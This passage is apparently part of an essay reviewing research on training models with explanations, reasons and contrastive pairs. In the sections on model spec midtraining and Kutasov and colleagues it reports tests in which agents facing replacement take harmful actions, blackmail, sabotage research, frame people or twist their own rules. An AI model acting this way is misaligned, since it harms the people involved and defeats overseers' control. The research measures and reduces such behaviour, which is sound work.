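They trained models on questions involving six kinds of social stereotype, then gave them instructions naming three kinds that hadn't appeared in training. When told to follow the stereotype, the Llama model did so 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the kinds it had trained on. When told to ignore it, the model gave the true answer 98% of the time. So the models had learned to act on the name of a feature, at least for features of a familiar sort, which a set of pairs about one feature doesn't teach.

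This worked less well when features overlapped. In an inference dataset built around three kinds of word overlap, Llama had more trouble with the kind it hadn't trained on. "The actor slept", which follows from "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", is an example of all three kinds, so an instruction to use just one of them is hard to interpret.

Words can also determine which of several features a model relies on when training never separates them. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), an agent earned a reward for picking the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature.

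Lampinen and colleagues trained other agents to also predict short explanations that mentioned only one of the three features. More than 85% of the time, these agents went by the feature in their explanations, even though they had seen no example that distinguished the features and their rewards were the same as before. This is the coin problem from the first section, but here explanations solved it instead of examples with the coin moved. However, a program supplied explanations throughout training, and the researchers had to know which feature they wanted in order to write that program. Each condition had only three training runs.

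### The same examples with different reasons

*Model spec midtraining*, a method from 2026, uses a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, and only then fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour.

To test the method, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies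 trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

The cheese conversations fitted both values equally well, and the earlier explanation determined which one the model extended to new subjects. This lesson also applies to minimally edited pairs, although the cheese conversations weren't pairs of that kind.

The researchers also tried the method on a serious problem. In their scenarios, an e-mail agent learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The table shows how often (in per cent) two models took a harmful action.

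| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

This comparison doesn't control for the total amount of training data. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to do as well as it did without them, but the documents added 41 million tokens. Given enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them.

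A further experiment expanded a spec of five rules in two ways that added the same amount of text, either explaining the values behind each rule or adding more detailed subrules. Both expansions reduced harmful actions. They differed more in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Both expansions helped on this one measure, but the explanations helped more.

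### Good actions with and without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared demonstrations with reasons for training Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They first tried the obvious remedy of generating thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuning Claude on transcripts in which it didn't take the unethical option.

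In a second version, they added an instruction encouraging Claude to think about ethics while it wrote the transcripts, then removed the instruction before training. In a very different dataset, a user faced the dilemma instead, and Claude gave advice. The last column shows how often Claude misbehaved in the test after training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
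| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Claude behaves well in every transcript in the first two training sets, so differences in how it acts can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. This is good evidence that demonstrations alone leave out something that reasons can supply, although the instruction may have improved the transcripts in other ways.

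The advice data did as well on the test as the largest set of scenarios like the test, and it used only about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering a wide range of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have missed this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

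In a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour in the test was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though the data was still about ethics. The experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice, and none of the datasets used contrastive pairs.

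Stating reasons doesn't solve the grader problem either, because a model could learn from a constitution what its developer wants to see without coming to want the same thing. The researchers found a possible sign of this in models trained on documents about the constitution, which answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. But models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it.

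### Pairs with reasons attached

Pairs and explanations aren't rivals, and a developer can use both. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, attached a written reason to each preference pair. They trained a model with DPO as usual and also trained it to produce the reason when shown the two answers and told which was better. For one pair, the loss is

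DPO loss − *γ* log *π*(reason | prompt, answers, preference),

where *π* is the probability that the model gives to the reason and *γ* sets how much the reason counts.

On one dataset, Mistral-7B-Instruct needed training on about 9,000 pairs without reasons before GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of its starting version 60% of the time. With reasons, it needed about 3,000 pairs, and its win rate rose above 66% with more. The model trained with reasons also gave answers less than a fifth as long and was slightly more accurate on trivia questions. The model may use a reason such as conciseness to identify which of the differences between two answers to learn from.

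The content of the reasons mattered. A model trained with the reasons shuffled among the pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the proper reasons, and a model trained with the meaning of each reason reversed won 10%. General reasons worked faster than detailed ones, perhaps because the same general reason applies to many pairs.

But these reasons were Mistral's guesses, not the developer's own account. Mistral generated them after seeing which answer had won, so it could have produced a respectable reason even if the label rewarded something bad. Just and colleagues also matched the two conditions on the number of pairs but not on the amount of text or computation, and the answers in their pairs weren't small edits of each other.

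Peng and colleagues combine contrast and explanation more closely. They ask a person which of two items is better and which features decided it, then treat every unmentioned feature as irrelevant. Suppose each item has two features, and someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature. The program swaps the second feature between the items and adds a new pair in which (0, 2) is better than (10, 1). With five unmentioned features, swapping different combinations of them can produce 31 new pairs from one short remark. For the third laptop prompt, "I declined because it isn't the user's laptop" would let a program change "hack" and keep the label.

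In tasks about choosing mushrooms and booking flights, combining this approach with direct questions about individual features gave more accurate reward models than the same number of plain comparisons. In a user study, the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a better fit for choosing mushrooms than for declining a request. It also treats features people don't mention as irrelevant, but people often leave out a reason because it seems too obvious.

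None of these studies compares contrastive pairs with explanations using equal resources. Si and colleagues come closest, because all their prompts contained 16 examples. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to the share of answers that followed the less usual of two features, averaged over their datasets.

| Help in the prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
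| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| An instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| An explanation after each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Eight distinguishing examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Explanations helped the instruction-trained model most, and newer models have much more training on instructions, which suggests that explanations should work even better on them. However, the explanations made the prompts longer, the distinguishing examples weren't edited pairs, and nobody changed the models' weights. A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of annotators' time and training text, include a mixture of pairs and explanations, and test the models on cases where the intended rule and the most likely alternatives give different answers.
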